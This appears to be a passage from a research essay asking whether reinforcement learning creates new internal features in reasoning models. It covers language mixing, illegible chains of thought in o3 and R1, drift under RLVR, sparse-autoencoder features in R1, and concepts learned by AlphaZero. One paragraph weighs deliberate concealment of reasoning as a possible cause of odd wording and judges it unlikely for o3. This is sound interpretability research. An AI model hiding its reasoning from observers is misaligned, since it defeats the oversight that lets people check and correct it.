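| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLHF | 8.4% |
| R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| R1 | SFT and RL, with the language reward | 27.1% |

On English problems, none of these models switched languages in more than 0.6% of answers. R1-Zero switched less often than R1, contrary to DeepSeek's account, possibly because Li and colleagues always took the most probable next token.

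The base Qwen model already switched languages sometimes, so the increase in switching looks like a reweighting of existing behavior. Li and colleagues also examined checkpoints from a smaller RL run and found that switching became more common as training continued. Answers that mixed languages tended to earn higher rewards than other answers to the same question, so GRPO reinforced them.

Some switches from Chinese to English save tokens. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two. Forcing QwQ-32B-Preview to answer Chinese problems only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 points but improved its results on questions from China's college entrance exam. Some of the loss on MATH500 could also come from blocking stock English phrases that the model relied on, such as "Final Answer".

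Other evidence points to pretraining as the source of the preferred language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that reasoning reverts to the dominant pretraining language as GRPO continues, which badly harms performance in languages with little training data. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) converted reasoning models' intermediate activations directly into token probabilities and found a mixture of scripts that closely matched the mixture in the written reasoning. This suggests that the models' internal processing favours the same languages as their text, but does not show whether RL caused the preference.

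### When the reasoning becomes hard to read

Some reasoning models write text much stranger than a mixture of two languages. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* includes an example from OpenAI's o3: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Such text does not by itself show that the model thinks in concepts that people do not have.

One widely cited result of this kind turned out to depend on how a company had hosted the model. In 2025, Jose reported that R1's reasoning was often illegible. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT Illegibility Revisited*, repeated the experiment with the same code, 100 science questions and automatic grader, but used a different hosting company:

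| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

On the questions where the original reasoning had been hardest to read, R1's answers were wrong 78% of the time on the original host and 48% on the second. The rerun convinced Jose that bad hosting had probably contaminated the R1 results. This removes much of the evidence that RL made R1's reasoning illegible, but it doesn't explain o3's text.

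Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that RL does cause such drift when a task is new to the model. They measure drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's output, including its final answers. They prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift, because its reward depends only on the answer, while SFT keeps drift below a fixed limit. They also prove that limiting drift always limits the highest achievable reward.

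The second proof does not show that readable reasoning costs performance. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly like the people who get it right, except for one error in a million attempts. Its drift is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.999999) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.000001) ≈ 1.06 nats

The drift grows without limit as the model's errors become rarer, even though every solution is in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller accept that changes in the answers alone can produce the divergence, but still count it as language drift.

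Their experiments are more relevant, though small. They used either RL or SFT to train three base models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. They showed parts of each solution, without the question, to three small chat models and checked whether those models could guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the RL solutions were harder to follow than the SFT solutions. For Qwen, which already solved many of the problems before training, there was almost no difference.

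Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. But the Llama model already answered about 8% of the problems correctly before RL, and they did not sample it repeatedly to see what else it could solve. They also compared RL with SFT on tidy worked solutions, so the result does not show that RL made the reasoning less legible than it was in the base model. In one of their examples of drift, the model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could simply be a mistake.

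### Strange words can label familiar features

Training could make a model's reasoning look bizarre without changing any of its features. If training swapped the vectors a model uses to read and write the words "consider" and "marinade", the model would compute exactly the same activations as before on any prompt that contained neither word, and it would solve the same problems equally often. A model could also write ordinary English while relying on features that no person would recognise.

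GRPO can easily produce strange, useless text because it reinforces every token in a rewarded answer, including a pointless repeated word. When the format reward did not require Tang and colleagues' 104-billion-parameter model to stop, it added endless garbled text after its answers, and the reward did not improve. This text could not have helped the model find the answers, because it came after them.

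*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists accidental habits of this kind among six possible causes of odd wording. The others are a more efficient private language, filler that helps the model escape a repetitive line of thought, random drift, conflicts between learned habits, and deliberate concealment. A private language is the strongest reason to suspect new concepts, but even its words could be new labels for old features. Concealment seems unlikely in o3's case. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in its reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary text, but only 6,943 times as common in puzzles about alignment, where it would have had more reason to hide something.

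Even readable signs of reasoning can be partly separate from what makes an answer correct. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examined how fine-tuning on R1's answers had changed the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter model. It approximated the change with a set of features, about 2.4% of which accounted for hesitation words. Removing those features shortened answers, often without affecting accuracy.

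### Feature dictionaries for R1

The interpretability company Goodfire trained two SAEs on the full 671-billion-parameter R1, one using general reasoning text and the other using mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports features for backtracking, division and answering quickly, among others. Steering with the division feature could change the operation R1 performed when asked for 1024 times 2. These concepts are familiar, but Goodfire chose the examples, so they provide little evidence about how many of the other features are unfamiliar.

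R1 also responded to steering in two ways that Goodfire had not seen in other models. Steering failed when applied from the start of the reasoning, and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of its English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt. Steering some features too strongly made R1 return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. Goodfire speculates that the model detects its own confusion and corrects itself, but has not tested this systematically.

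These findings don't show what RL added, because Goodfire did not compare R1 with its base model, and R1 was trained with SFT as well as RL. A backtracking feature in R1 could easily have come from pretraining, since Ward and colleagues found a related direction in a base Llama model.

A better test would compare R1-Zero with its base model, because no SFT took place between them. Mukherjee and colleagues have already compared the two models' weights. Goodfire has released the R1 dictionaries publicly as *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, so researchers could apply them to both models' activations on the same text. They would still need to train a dictionary on R1-Zero to find features that R1 does not share.

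### What AlphaZero learned without people

DeepMind trained its chess program, AlphaZero, using RL and no human examples. Its network started with random weights and learned by playing against itself, so any chess concepts inside it came from that training.

McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network with probes, simple models trained to predict a property, such as which side has more material, from the network's activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts, even though nothing in training had encouraged the network to play or represent chess as people do. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

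A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the network uses it. Still, the result makes it less likely that a network needs human data to develop human-like features. Some concepts are probably useful to any system trained to win at chess. Similarly, RL might preserve or even build human-like mathematical features in a language model because they help it solve problems.

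In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. They looked for directions in its activations that could explain its choices in complex positions. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples, and they compared AlphaZero's games with human games to check that it was new. They then turned the concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, who became better at solving such positions after studying AlphaZero's moves and part of its search. The experiment is evidence that people can learn some of these concepts, but with only four players, it is weaker evidence of how much the concepts improve human play.

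AlphaZero shows that RL can create features, including some unfamiliar to experts. But it started with no useful features, so it had to build them. A language model already has a very large number of features before RL, and on-policy RL tends to find solutions close to what the model already does. AlphaZero also learned from a search that compared possible moves at each position, which gave it much more information than a single reward for a correct final answer. Its example makes it more plausible that RL creates new features in language models, but we can't infer from it how often this happens.

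### New theorems as evidence

In 2026, frontier AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Sullivan and Koller cite the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. They credit recent progress in reasoning mainly to larger-scale RL.

These results show that an RL-trained model can do more than repeat solutions from its training data, since the problem had no existing solution, but they do not show that RL created the features the model used to find the proof. Gains on the separate steps of a long solution multiply, so reweighting alone could enable a model to solve a famous open problem even when no practical amount of sampling from the base model would solve it.

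A model can also introduce a new concept in a proof without having a stored feature for it. It can write a definition and then use attention to refer back to it, combining features it already has. Developers of frontier systems may also add SFT, tools and a great deal of computation for each problem, so RL is not the only difference between these systems and their base models.

It is unclear whether any laboratory has published a comparison of such a system's internals before and after RL. Such a comparison could apply the four conditions for a new feature, with the starting model given the finished proof as input.
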